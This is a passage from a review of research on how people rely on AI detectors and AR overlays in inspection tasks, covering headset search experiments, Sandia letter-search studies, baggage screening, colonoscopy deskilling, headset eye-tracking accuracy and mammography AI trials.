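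Time to coffee = walking distance ÷ 1 metre per second + 15 seconds for each person in the queue

A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting takes 55 seconds, while one 20 metres away with three people waiting takes 65, so the nearer machine is the worse choice.

Participants wore an Apple Vision Pro and saw the information both on a minimap, which was a flat plan of the two floors, and in an embedded view. The embedded view overlaid a full-size 3D model on the building, so that the machines and the lifelike figures queuing at them showed through the walls. In half the trials, a simulated AI recommended a machine. Of every eight recommendations, five were for the best machine, two for a middling one and one for the worst. Liu and colleagues call this 75% accurate because they give half a point for a middling choice. They scored participants the same way, but didn't tell them how accurate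 the AI was or whether their own choices were right.

| | Minimap | Embedded view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Over-reliance, trials in eight | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Under-reliance, trials in eight | 0.84 | 1.63 |

Participants could over-rely on the AI in only three of the eight trials. They accepted nearly half of its poor recommendations with the embedded view and about a quarter with the minimap.

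The researchers had expected the opposite, because people using the embedded view don't have to match a map to the building. They conclude that the embedded view led mainly to over-reliance. They base this on a comparison with random choice, which would produce 0.75 cases of over-reliance and 4.25 of under-reliance in eight trials. With the embedded view, over-reliance was above the random level and under-reliance was well below it. But someone choosing at random accepts only a quarter of all recommendations, and anyone who takes a fairly good adviser seriously will accept more than that.

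The minimap is a fairer comparison, and against it the embedded view roughly doubled both over-reliance and under-reliance. This suggests that participants became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which signal detection theory calls a drop in sensitivity. If they had only become readier to accept advice, over-reliance would have risen and under-reliance would have fallen. The embedded view also lowered scores by 0.22 when participants had no AI advice, which supports this reading.

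Interviews with participants help explain the drop. A machine behind a wall looked close even when the walk to it was long, and overlapping figures made the queues hard to count. Participants were no less confident with the embedded view, so they may not have realised how much worse their choices were.

There is also some evidence that participants deferred more to the AI with the embedded view. With that view, they scored 0.20 higher than without AI when the AI recommended the best machine, and 0.16 lower when it did not. With the minimap, neither difference was significant. Most participants (22 of 32) said that with the minimap they made their own choice before consulting the AI. With the embedded view, they often started from the AI's recommendation, and several said that its realistic appearance made them trust it more.

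Some of this deference was sensible. Participants scored 0.66 on their own with the embedded view, and the AI scored 0.75, so they would have done better accepting every recommendation than they did choosing among them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an overlay can make advice hard to check than that it makes people too trusting.

One clear advantage of the embedded view was that participants made fewer mistakes when pointing towards the machine they had chosen, which would help someone who then had to walk there. Inspectors who use AR to see pipes or cables behind a wall might get the same benefit, but also have the same difficulty judging distance. They should have less trouble judging distance when the overlay is a box around a crack on a visible surface.

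### Wrong advice in words

People can over-rely on guidance in a headset even when no cue points to anything. In a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) tested an AR system in which a language model gave guidance on tasks with an experimental juice mixer. In the first study, 18 people received accurate guidance and another 18 received none. Trust in the guidance was moderate and stayed stable over the tasks.

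In the second study, 18 people received guidance that contained errors. Their trust fell after the early errors, then stabilised below the level in the first study. Participants who trusted the guidance more relied on it more when it was wrong and performed worse. Eye tracking suggested they checked it less.

These are correlations in a small group. High trust may have led people to check less, or checking less may have given them fewer reasons to lose trust. The fall in trust after early errors fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that people use an aid more cautiously once they have seen it fail. It also suggests that an inspector's first week with a new system could influence how closely they check it later.

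### The most helpful cue and the most dangerous one

The lumberjack effect is the idea that the best aid does the most harm when it fails, named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Warden and colleagues' results with blocks fit this idea, but the results of the HoloLens 2 experiment in Warden's thesis do not. One possible reason is that the wrong objects among the blocks were nearly identical to the right ones, while those in the outdoor scenes were rocks, logs and scrap that were easier to tell apart.

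The table shows how often people chose correctly in the search experiments. The rows for Warden's thesis combine all the cues that gave a location.

| Task and cue | No cue | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, arrow (Warden and colleagues) | 65% | 89% | 13% |
| Blocks, picture (Warden and colleagues) | 65% | 80% | 43% |
| Blocks, detector's arrow (Raikwar) | 90% | About 98%, inferred | 33% |
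| Outdoor scene, desktop (Warden) | 87% | 97% | 75% |
| Outdoor scene, HoloLens 2 (Warden) | 75% | 97% | 49% |
| Outdoor scene, virtual reality (Warden) | 53% | 87% | 42% |

People did worse with a wrong cue than with no cue in every experiment. The loss was more than 50 percentage points with an arrow among blocks, and between 10 and 26 points in the outdoor scenes. This is only a hint that look-alikes caused the larger loss, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If they did, wrong cues could be especially harmful in inspection, where detectors tend to mark the stains and scratches that most resemble defects.

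A cue that does great harm when wrong can still be better overall. With the blocks, if 83% of cues are right, people choose correctly 76% of the time with the arrow and 74% with the picture, and the arrow is much faster. The arrow leads to more correct choices than the picture as long as more than 77% of cues are right.

These totals treat all errors as equally serious. Wrong cues lead to errors on 15% of all trials with the arrow and 10% with the picture. Errors despite a correct cue are less common with the arrow (9%) than with the picture (17%). If an error caused by a wrong cue is more than about one and a half times as harmful as an error made despite a correct cue, the picture causes less harm overall, though it is still slower.

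For an inspector, an overlay that marks a cracked weld as sound is usually a more serious error than one that flags a sound weld as cracked. A false alarm becomes more dangerous if it leads the inspector to stop searching. In Raikwar's experiment and Warden's thesis, each search had one ordinary target, so anyone who accepted the wrong object also missed the right one. An inspector who expects several cracks has a reason to keep looking after a false alarm.

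The lumberjack effect is therefore a risk for cues that point to a single object, especially when that object resembles the target and people have nothing to compare it with. The evidence does not show that the effect applies to every helpful cue, or that anchoring a cue to a real-world location causes the risk.

### What a study of working inspectors would need

Most cues in these experiments were right, but 11 of every 12 marks from the example machine were false because defects were rare. Inspectors might learn to dismiss such marks rather than follow them. A realistic study would need working inspectors, mostly defect-free items and the errors of a real detector.

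It would also have to include defects that the detector misses. In the search experiments, a wrong cue still pointed at an object, which the person could examine and grow suspicious. When the detector misses a crack, there is no mark to prompt the inspector to look there. Warden's unmarked explosives are the closest comparison, but the students knew that the cues would never mark them, whereas an inspector doesn't know which defects the software will miss.

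To measure the influence of the marks, some inspectors would have to judge the same items without them. Otherwise, if an inspector rejects a stained but sound weld, researchers can't tell whether the box led to the rejection or the stain simply looked like a crack. The study should also show the same information both as a mark fixed to the surface and as a marked photograph in the corner of the display. Adding a reference picture to half the cues of each kind would test whether people catch more errors because of where the cue appears or because they have something to compare the item with.

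Collecting enough missed defects would be difficult. The example machine misses one defect in every 1,000 items, so an inspector would need to examine about 10,000 items to encounter ten. Making misses more common would shorten the study, but inspectors who notice the extra failures might become more careful than they are at work. Researchers could instead use seeded tests, placing known defects in normal work over several months and hiding the software's marks on some of them.

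## Why inspectors stop checking reliable machines

The headset experiments tested how people respond to a few wrong cues in a single session. An inspector who works with the same detector for months also learns that checking it rarely reveals a mistake. This can lead to a reliability paradox, in which people catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes as the machine improves.

### What one more check is worth

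The example factory machine marks nine in ten defects, and one in 892 unmarked items is defective. If it takes 20 seconds to examine an unmarked item, an inspector who recognises every defect will work for about five hours to find one that the machine missed. If the manufacturer improves the machine so that it marks 99% of defects, finding a missed one will take about 50 hours, because each check takes as much effort as before but is a tenth as likely to find a defect.

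An inspector who examines 500 unmarked items has a 57% chance of finding nothing with the original machine and a 95% chance with the improved one. After each check that finds nothing, it is reasonable to expect the same from the next. But an inspector who checks less for this reason also finds fewer of the machine's errors, so the machine seems more reliable than it is. A missed defect may not be discovered until the part fails, long after the inspection has been forgotten.

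### Complacency or good sense

Checking a reliable machine less is sometimes reasonable. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error would be, so the same amount could be sensible for a bottle cap but complacent for an aircraft part. Researchers therefore have to establish how much checking is warranted before they can call anyone complacent. Showing that people catch a smaller share of errors is not enough, because this also happens when they sensibly check less.

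Researchers could pay participants for each item they finish, fine them for each defect they miss, and calculate how much checking would earn them the most. Complacent participants would check less than that. The researchers could also raise the fine without changing the machine, which should make a sensible person check more. If participants checked more only after learning the machine's true error rate, they had probably been overestimating its reliability. The study would also have to measure the checking itself, for example by recording the time spent or the area examined, because people can look carefully at a defect and still not recognise it.

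*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* proposes paying people a bonus for each machine error they find. It also suggests varying the number of images between errors to test whether people become less watchful during a long run of correct results.

### Sandia's letter searches

The letter-search experiments at Sandia National Laboratories varied a detector's accuracy and measured how many of its errors people caught. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with a centred crossbar, and the other letters had crossbars slightly off centre. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that people without a detector judged 79% of images correctly. The fuller 2024 paper gives 80% and reports that these people found about 74% of the Ts.

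In the second experiment, 208 online workers each judged 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. A simulated detector helped them by drawing a box around any letter it classified as a T. The researchers set its accuracy at one of six levels, from 50% to 95%.

Even the 50% detector helped. People who used it judged 87% of images correctly, but would have scored only 67% if they had followed it blindly. It marked some Ts that they might otherwise have missed, and they could easily see when a boxed letter was not a T. The scoring was slightly generous, because answering "target present" for an image with a T counted as correct even if the person had mistaken a different, boxed letter for the T.

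The table shows results for three of the more accurate detectors. A false mark here is a box in an image with no T, and a missed T is a T in an image with no box.

| Detector's accuracy | Images people judged correctly | False marks people caught | Missed Ts people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

People using the 90% detector caught about half of the Ts it missed, while people with no detector found 74% of all Ts. This comparison may understate how much the detector reduced searching, because its users had to have a record of high-quality online work and the unaided group did not. Even so, people overlooked fewer Ts with the better detector. The 70% detector drew no box on 12 images that contained a T, and people overlooked about four of those Ts. The 90% detector drew no box on four such images, and people overlooked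 about two.

The share of errors people caught did not fall as consistently as the conference paper by Gastelum and colleagues suggests. In the second experiment, people caught significantly fewer false marks with the 95% detector than with the 50% one, but they were poor at catching missed Ts with every detector. The third experiment had 587 participants, who did not need the same record of good work. When two-thirds of the detector's errors were missed Ts, people caught 46% of those Ts with a 70% detector and 26% with a 90% one. But when two-thirds of the errors were false marks, people caught 58% of the false marks with the 70% detector and 89% with the 90% one. The paradox is therefore a risk, but it does not appear every time a detector improves.

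People's beliefs about the detector also mattered. Among those using the 50% detector, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overconfidence may have led them to search less, or they may have overestimated the detector because they had noticed fewer of its errors. Both could be true, since an inspector who checks less finds fewer errors and so has less reason to check.

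### Why a missing mark is harder to catch

A person has to examine only one letter to reject a false mark, but up to ten to catch a T that the detector missed. Nothing tells them which images need more care. Even if they search, they may not find the T, since people without a detector missed about a quarter of them.

Response times in the third experiment suggest that people made the two types of mistake for different reasons. Those who accepted a false mark answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked closely at the letter. Those who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found one, so many of them had probably searched without success. Extra care can prevent almost all mistakes of the first type but only some of the second.

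The fourth experiment tested a way to encourage more care. The researchers told some people that correctly identifying images without a T was the most important part of the task. These people spent longer on images with no box and caught more of the Ts that the detector had missed. With the 70% detector, they caught 51% of these Ts, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. With the 90% detector, the difference was smaller (38% compared with 30%). Even the people given this instruction overlooked about half or more of the Ts that the detector had missed.

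On a bridge, the difference in effort is much larger. An inspector can judge a marked spot by looking at one weld, but may have to examine every unmarked weld on the span to find a crack the software missed.

### Experts, novices and cooling towers

Gastelum and colleagues also tried a task closer to nuclear inspection, in which people decided whether photographs showed the curved cooling towers typical of power stations. The photographs also contained smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated detector was right 80% of the time. The participants were online workers and a few nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia.

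Correct boxes helped both groups, but helped novices more. Wrong advice made the novices less accurate than they were without a detector, but had little effect on the experts' accuracy. Knowing what a cooling tower looks like may have protected the experts, while novices who were unsure could only defer to the box. This would also explain why, in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021), false marks reduced accuracy in the letter search only with the most accurate detector, but did so in the cooling-tower task with a detector that was 80% accurate.

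The test included so few experts that it could easily have missed moderate harm. It was also short, so it shows more about whether experts can recognise an error than whether they will keep looking for one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts too. Gastelum and colleagues add that nuclear inspectors sometimes have to assess unfamiliar equipment, and may then behave more like novices.

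### Baggage screeners with an automated aid

Airport research has tested working inspectors and directly measured how much people search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each whole bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it they examined. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time framed the image in red for "threat" or green for "no threat".

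With the aid, people stopped searching threat-free bags sooner and left more of each bag covered. This is direct evidence that they checked less, but not that they were complacent, because they had good reason to trust a green frame. Half of all bags contained a threat, but only one in 23 of those with a green frame did. The aid never missed a threat until the last few bags of each block of 60.

Even so, the aid reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%. People became more likely to report a threat but no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the aid's errors were mostly false alarms. Time pressure reduced accuracy more, from 90.4% for people with ten seconds per bag to 83.7% for those with five, and most of the extra errors were missed threats. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that time pressure made people depend more on the aid, although they cite earlier studies with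 tighter time limits that did find this.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time and never missed a threat, though it sometimes marked the wrong object. Students with the aid were better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones (a d′ of 1.49, versus 1.15 without it). Screeners with the aid did about as well as those without it (2.33 and 2.29), and three of the 15 screeners given the aid kept it switched off.

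Students and screeners gave the aid similar trust ratings. Students who trusted it more also agreed more often with its alarms, but screeners' ratings were not clearly related to what they did. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a poor way to find out whether experienced inspectors are still checking.

The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and 96% of its all-clears, while the students agreed with 58% and 88%. Because the screeners' figures were close to the aid's reliability, Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts could judge how reliable it was. But a perfect screener who ignored the aid would also agree with it as often as it was right, so high agreement may show only that someone is good at reading X-rays. To find out whether screeners relied on the aid sensibly, researchers would need to include threats that it missed.

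### When defects are rare

Even without a machine, people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) cites laboratory research in which people found fewer than 27% of the targets when only 0.078% of images contained one. In the factory example, defects are nearly as rare among unmarked items, at about 0.11%. A good detector marks most of the defects, so the few left among the unmarked items, which only the inspector will check, are harder to find.

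The effect is partly a change of criterion, in that people want more evidence before they report a threat when nearly every earlier alarm or image has been harmless. Speed and colleagues tested this at Sandia with simulated alarms at a guarded perimeter, where birds, animals or weather caused most alarms. The 12 participants were generally more inclined to say "no threat" when attacks were rarer, even though the researchers had made the attacks too easy to spot. Assuming that an ambiguous shape is probably harmless is reasonable when threats are rare, but dangerous if a single miss can be a disaster.

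The rarity of threats may affect some inspectors less than others. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* argues that good baggage screeners are relatively resistant to this effect because they search every place that could hide a threat and consider each possible interpretation before clearing the bag. Airports also make screeners see threats more often by adding pictures of them to images of real bags.

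### When most alarms are false

An unreliable detector can cause the opposite problem, known as the cry-wolf effect or alarm fatigue, where people dismiss true alarms along with false ones. In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested for this effect with 122 airport screeners in a simulated baggage task. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether to send the bag for further search. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, gives the results for three simulated detectors.

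| Detector | Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Alarms that were true | Alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are close, but this alone does not show a problem, because a perfect screener would accept exactly the true alarms. However, the screeners often dismissed true alarms. With the first detector, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator attached. Screener and detector together therefore found fewer bare explosives than the detector would have found alone. The screeners did help by clearing most of the false alarms, and they accepted true alarms more often than false ones.

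Earlier false alarms may not be the only reason for the dismissals. A bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, even to a trained screener, so some screeners may have examined the marked area carefully and judged it safe. They did much better with complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them, depending on the detector. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every marked bag for a further search if fewer than half of a detector's alarms are true. That search can include a chemical test for traces of explosive, which provides evidence not available from the X-ray.

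At a real checkpoint, an even smaller share of the first detector's alarms would be correct, only 4% to 8%, because CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of X-ray images there contain an explosive, nearly always a simulated one. CASRA expected newer scanners to reduce the false alarm rate to 5% or less. But if a detector marked 86% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags, only 15% to 26% of its alarms would be correct, so better scanners alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

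### Whether to accept more false alarms

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to accept more false marks in return for fewer missed targets, because people are better at catching false marks. They do not want so many false marks that people stop paying attention, and they expect inspectors to ask colleagues about doubtful ones. The third letter-search experiment gives this advice some further support. When false marks made up two-thirds of the errors of a 90% accurate detector, people caught 89% of the false marks and 44% of the missed Ts. When false marks made up one-third of the errors, people caught 50% of the false marks and 26% of the missed Ts. Frequent false marks may have reminded people that the detector could be wrong, although the difference for missed Ts could be due to chance.

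But false marks made up a smaller share of all marks in these experiments than they would in most inspections. In the second experiment, 44% to 94% of boxes were on a real T, depending on the detector's accuracy. In the factory example, only 8% of marks are correct, and lowering the threshold so that the machine marks 95% of defects would reduce this to 5%. If inspectors also began to dismiss one more correct mark in every 19, they would catch no more defects than before.

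False alarms also take time from other work. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an earlier experiment in which people did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. They did worse when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, because they had to stop and evaluate every alert. A bridge inspector who has to steer a lift while responding to AI alerts is in a similar position.

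Sandia's advice therefore makes most sense when a brief look can show whether an alarm is correct, as with a missing bolt. It is riskier when a harmless mark looks like a real defect, just as food can look like bare explosives on an X-ray. A lower threshold may still be worthwhile in such cases, but only if an alarm triggers a different test instead of another look at the same image.

### Skills after months with an aid

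Inspectors who search less may also become worse at searching. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a flexible camera and software can mark possible growths on a monitor. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, either before or after their clinics introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

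Sánchez treats this as a warning sign that needs further testing, because simple before-and-after comparisons are open to other explanations, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* cautions that even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to searching less thoroughly, which could be easier to reverse.

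A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
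| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, their results were about the same as before, adjusted for differences between patients. They had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

The trial makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule one out. Given its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%. The AI did not help these doctors, and people who never come to depend on an aid have less opportunity to lose skill because of it. The trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, so doctors could have become worse at noticing them without any change in Pedersen and colleagues' results. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which much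 of the benefit of AI came from growths of 5 mm or less.

Inspectors most need their own skill when the device is unavailable or a defect is of a type the software was not built to find. A new inspector who has always worked with the software may never have learned to search well without it, and the Norwegian results suggest that using it would not teach them to.

### From desktop screens to glasses

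Most of this evidence comes from people judging pictures on a desktop screen. The colonoscopy studies took place during real medical work, but those doctors also watched a monitor. Smart glasses and headsets could make the problem better or worse.

Checking an unmarked area usually takes more effort on a real structure than in the letter search, where a person could examine all ten letters in a few seconds without moving. A bridge inspector may have to walk back along a beam or reposition a lift, which makes it more tempting to assume that an unmarked beam is sound.

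A check on site can also be more conclusive than one on a screen, because the inspector can get evidence that the detector's photograph lacks by viewing a dark line from another angle, wiping it or measuring it. If the inspector goes to look, this should make false marks easier to reject and may help with some cracks that the camera could not capture well.

Inspectors' motivation is also likely to differ from that of the online workers in Sandia's letter searches, who earned two dollars each and had little to lose by being wrong. An inspector may have to answer for a missed crack. But those workers judged only 120 images in one session, and even the best simulated detector made six errors on them. An inspector might wear a display for weeks without noticing an error, and none of these experiments tested how that affects checking.

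## Using eye tracking to measure and direct attention

Many headsets have cameras that track the wearer's eyes. Their data could show whether an inspector who missed a crack ever looked at it, and whether inspectors still look at unmarked steel after months of using a reliable detector. Software could also use the data during the inspection, for example to point out an area the inspector has skipped.

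### From an image of the eye to a point on the steel

Most eye trackers shine invisible infrared light on the eye and film the pupil and the reflections. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflections, and software uses this movement to calculate the direction of gaze. Because eyes differ, the wearer first calibrates the tracker by looking at dots in known positions.

The HoloLens 2 tracks the eyes with two infrared cameras and is calibrated with nine dots. About 30 times a second, it estimates the origin and direction of the wearer's gaze (Kapp, Barz and colleagues, 2021, *ARETT*). Software extends a line in that direction until it meets a virtual object or the headset's 3D model of the room, and records the meeting point as the point of gaze. An error in the 3D model therefore shifts the recorded gaze, just as it shifts a mark on a crack. The headset also gives one combined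 line for both eyes, so software cannot use the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight to tell whether the wearer is reading a floating label or looking through it at the weld behind.

The next step is to group these samples into fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. One common method treats any movement faster than 30 degrees a second as a jump between fixations. At 30 samples a second, that threshold is one degree between samples. The noise in a walking wearer's data is about that large, so the method can split one steady look into several short ones. Kapp and colleagues had an expert separate the fixations by hand because automatic methods have trouble with wearers who move.

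### From degrees to centimetres

Researchers give a tracker's error as an angle, which covers more of the surface the farther away it is:

Error on the surface = distance × tan(angular error)

For an inspector two metres from a beam, a one-degree eye-tracking error shifts the recorded gaze by 3.5 cm (200 cm × 0.0175), enough to place it on the neighbouring rivet. This figure applies when the inspector faces the surface squarely. If they look along the beam at 60 degrees from square-on, the same error covers about 7 cm.

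Kapp and colleagues measured the HoloLens 2's error in 17 people, who looked at targets that stayed in front of their heads while they stood still or walked. They then calculated how wide a target must be to catch 95% of the gaze samples aimed at its centre:

Smallest usable target = 2 × (average error + 2 × scatter of the samples)

At two metres, eye tracking for a person standing still had an average error of 2.85 cm and a scatter of 1.35 cm, so a target would need to be 11.1 cm wide.

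| Distance | Average error, standing | Average error, walking | Smallest usable target, standing | Smallest usable target, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.9 cm | 2.3 cm | 3.4 cm | 12.1 cm |
| 1 m | 1.6 cm | 3.4 cm | 5.8 cm | 20.0 cm |
| 2 m | 2.9 cm | 5.1 cm | 11.1 cm | 35.4 cm |
| 4 m | 5.0 cm | 9.8 cm | 22.5 cm | 69.8 cm |

Walking reduces eye-tracking accuracy more in some headsets than in others. *Eye Tracking Performance in Mobile Mixed Reality* (Awasthi, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compared the HoloLens 2 with two other headsets. The HoloLens 2 was the most accurate when wearers used a chin rest, but it lost the most accuracy when they walked. The researchers suspect the cause is its flip-up visor, which can move relative to the eyes. A HoloLens 2 built into a hard hat, as in InspectAR, might shift similarly.

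Calibration can also fail unnoticed. *An Assessment of the Eye Tracking Signal Quality Captured in the HoloLens* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2021) reports that HoloLens 2 recordings from 30 adults looked uncalibrated and became notably more accurate when corrected afterwards.

Newer measurements show that accuracy depends heavily on the device. *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of three virtual reality headsets on 30 students using a chin rest. The typical error was 1.04 degrees with the Meta Quest Pro, 1.50 with the HTC VIVE Pro Eye and 2.41 with the HTC VIVE Focus Vision, or between 3.6 and 8.4 cm at two metres. Even with the Quest Pro, about one student in 20 had errors of at least 6.7 degrees (over 23 cm at two metres) on at least one target in 20. The VIVE Pro Eye's error rose by 0.7 degrees in a later test with a darker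 background, though this may be because the headset had slipped by then.

Software also affects accuracy. Chernysh and colleagues cite a comparison in which a newer program reduced the typical error from 1.07 to 0.79 degrees on equivalent hardware. An organisation that compared its inspectors' gaze before and after such an update could mistake a better tracker for a change in behaviour. Some manufacturers don't share raw gaze data. *Measuring eye-tracking accuracy and its impact on usability in apple vision pro* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found an error of about one degree on that headset, but developers had no access to its raw gaze data at the time.

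### What gaze measures can show

Four measures are especially relevant to inspection.

| Measure | Definition | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze coverage | Share of the inspected area on which the eyes have fixated | That a large area got no direct look | That the person would have recognised a defect there |
| Time to first fixation | Time until the eyes first land on a particular spot | Whether a cue draws the eyes sooner | Whether the person noticed anything on that first look |
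| Dwell time | Total time the eyes rest on a spot | The difference between a glance and a long look | Whether a long look reflects care, doubt or confusion |
| Return looks | Number of times the eyes leave a spot and come back | That the person may be comparing or reconsidering | Whether the comparison led to the right answer |

Gaze coverage depends on how far around each fixation a person is assumed to see. The mammography study by Gommers and colleagues described below counts everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered, which at two metres is a circle about 17 cm across. Doubling that angle would give each circle four times the area, so measured coverage would rise even if the inspector looked at nothing more. A hairline crack 15 cm from the point of gaze would then count as examined, although the inspector might have been unable to see it.

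Because of inattentional blindness, looking directly at a defect does not prove that an inspector noticed it. People can also notice things without looking directly at them. In Sterchi and colleagues' airport experiment, screeners detected a larger share of familiar threats than they looked at directly. Lucky guesses or tracking error may explain some of the difference, but screeners probably spotted some of the threats with their peripheral vision.

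Researchers use dwell time to divide misses into three types. A miss is a search error if the eyes never landed on the target, a recognition error if they rested there for up to a second, and a decision error if they stayed longer. The one-second limit is a convention. A person might recognise a suspicious shape and dismiss it in half a second, or stare at it for two seconds while thinking about something else.

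### Twelve radiologists with an accurate AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues used these measures in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) to study how AI changes the way radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 women's mammograms, half of which showed cancer, on a desktop screen. They did this first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

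Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), gives the full account. The radiologists saw an overall risk category as soon as they opened a case, but had to click a button to see the marked regions and their scores. The main outcome was the area under the curve, the chance that a radiologist rates a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing would give a value of 0.5.

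| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Missed cancers, out of 900 readings | 165 | 115 |
| False alarms, out of 900 readings | 99 | 80 |
| Gaze coverage of the breast | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Dwell time on the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time to first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

The area under the curve clearly improved, and coverage and dwell time clearly changed. The drop in missed cancers was not quite statistically significant, and the drop in false alarms could easily be due to chance. With the AI, the radiologists spent five seconds less on cases it rated low-risk and about ten seconds more on those it rated medium-high, while their average time hardly changed.

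The radiologists did not look at cancers sooner with AI. Gommers suggests that they followed their usual search until they clicked to display the marks, and then concentrated on the marked regions. Coverage was 7.5% before the click and 4.7% after.

Without AI, about 13% of the missed cancers were search errors. In the other 87%, the radiologist had looked at or near the cancer, usually for more than a second. With AI, search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from 50 to 24, and decision errors from 94 to 81. The AI seems to have mainly helped radiologists find and recognise cancers, and done less to correct their decisions after a long look. But the change in the mix of errors was not statistically significant. To allow for tracking error, the researchers also counted a look within three degrees of the cancer's edge as a look at the cancer, so some search errors may have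 been classed as recognition or decision errors.

Searching less of the breast was mostly safe with this software. Its area under the curve was 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help, and it rated no case with cancer as low-risk. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe says the radiologists could have trusted it more. But there is a hint of danger in the four cancer cases that it rated only intermediate risk. Radiologists asked for follow-up in 22 of 48 readings of these cases without AI and 19 of 48 with it. In one case, eight radiologists asked for follow-up without AI but only four did with it.

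The AI session always came second, so familiarity with the images may have contributed to the narrower search. By contrast, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that radiologists covered more of the lungs when the software's marks were on the image from the start. They also found abnormalities sooner but spent longer on each image.

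### Ten readers with wrong suggestions

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many AI errors. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in 14 healthy ones. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

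Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy case, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases instead of 21%.

The readers missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had become less willing to call women back in the second round, with or without the AI's influence. The AI's scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the AI's three marks had scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but two did with it. A low score on a harmless spot is arguably good advice, even though the study counted the mark as an error.

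Gaze changed much less than accuracy did. In the cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. This alone seems unlikely to explain a 32-percentage-point drop in accuracy, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

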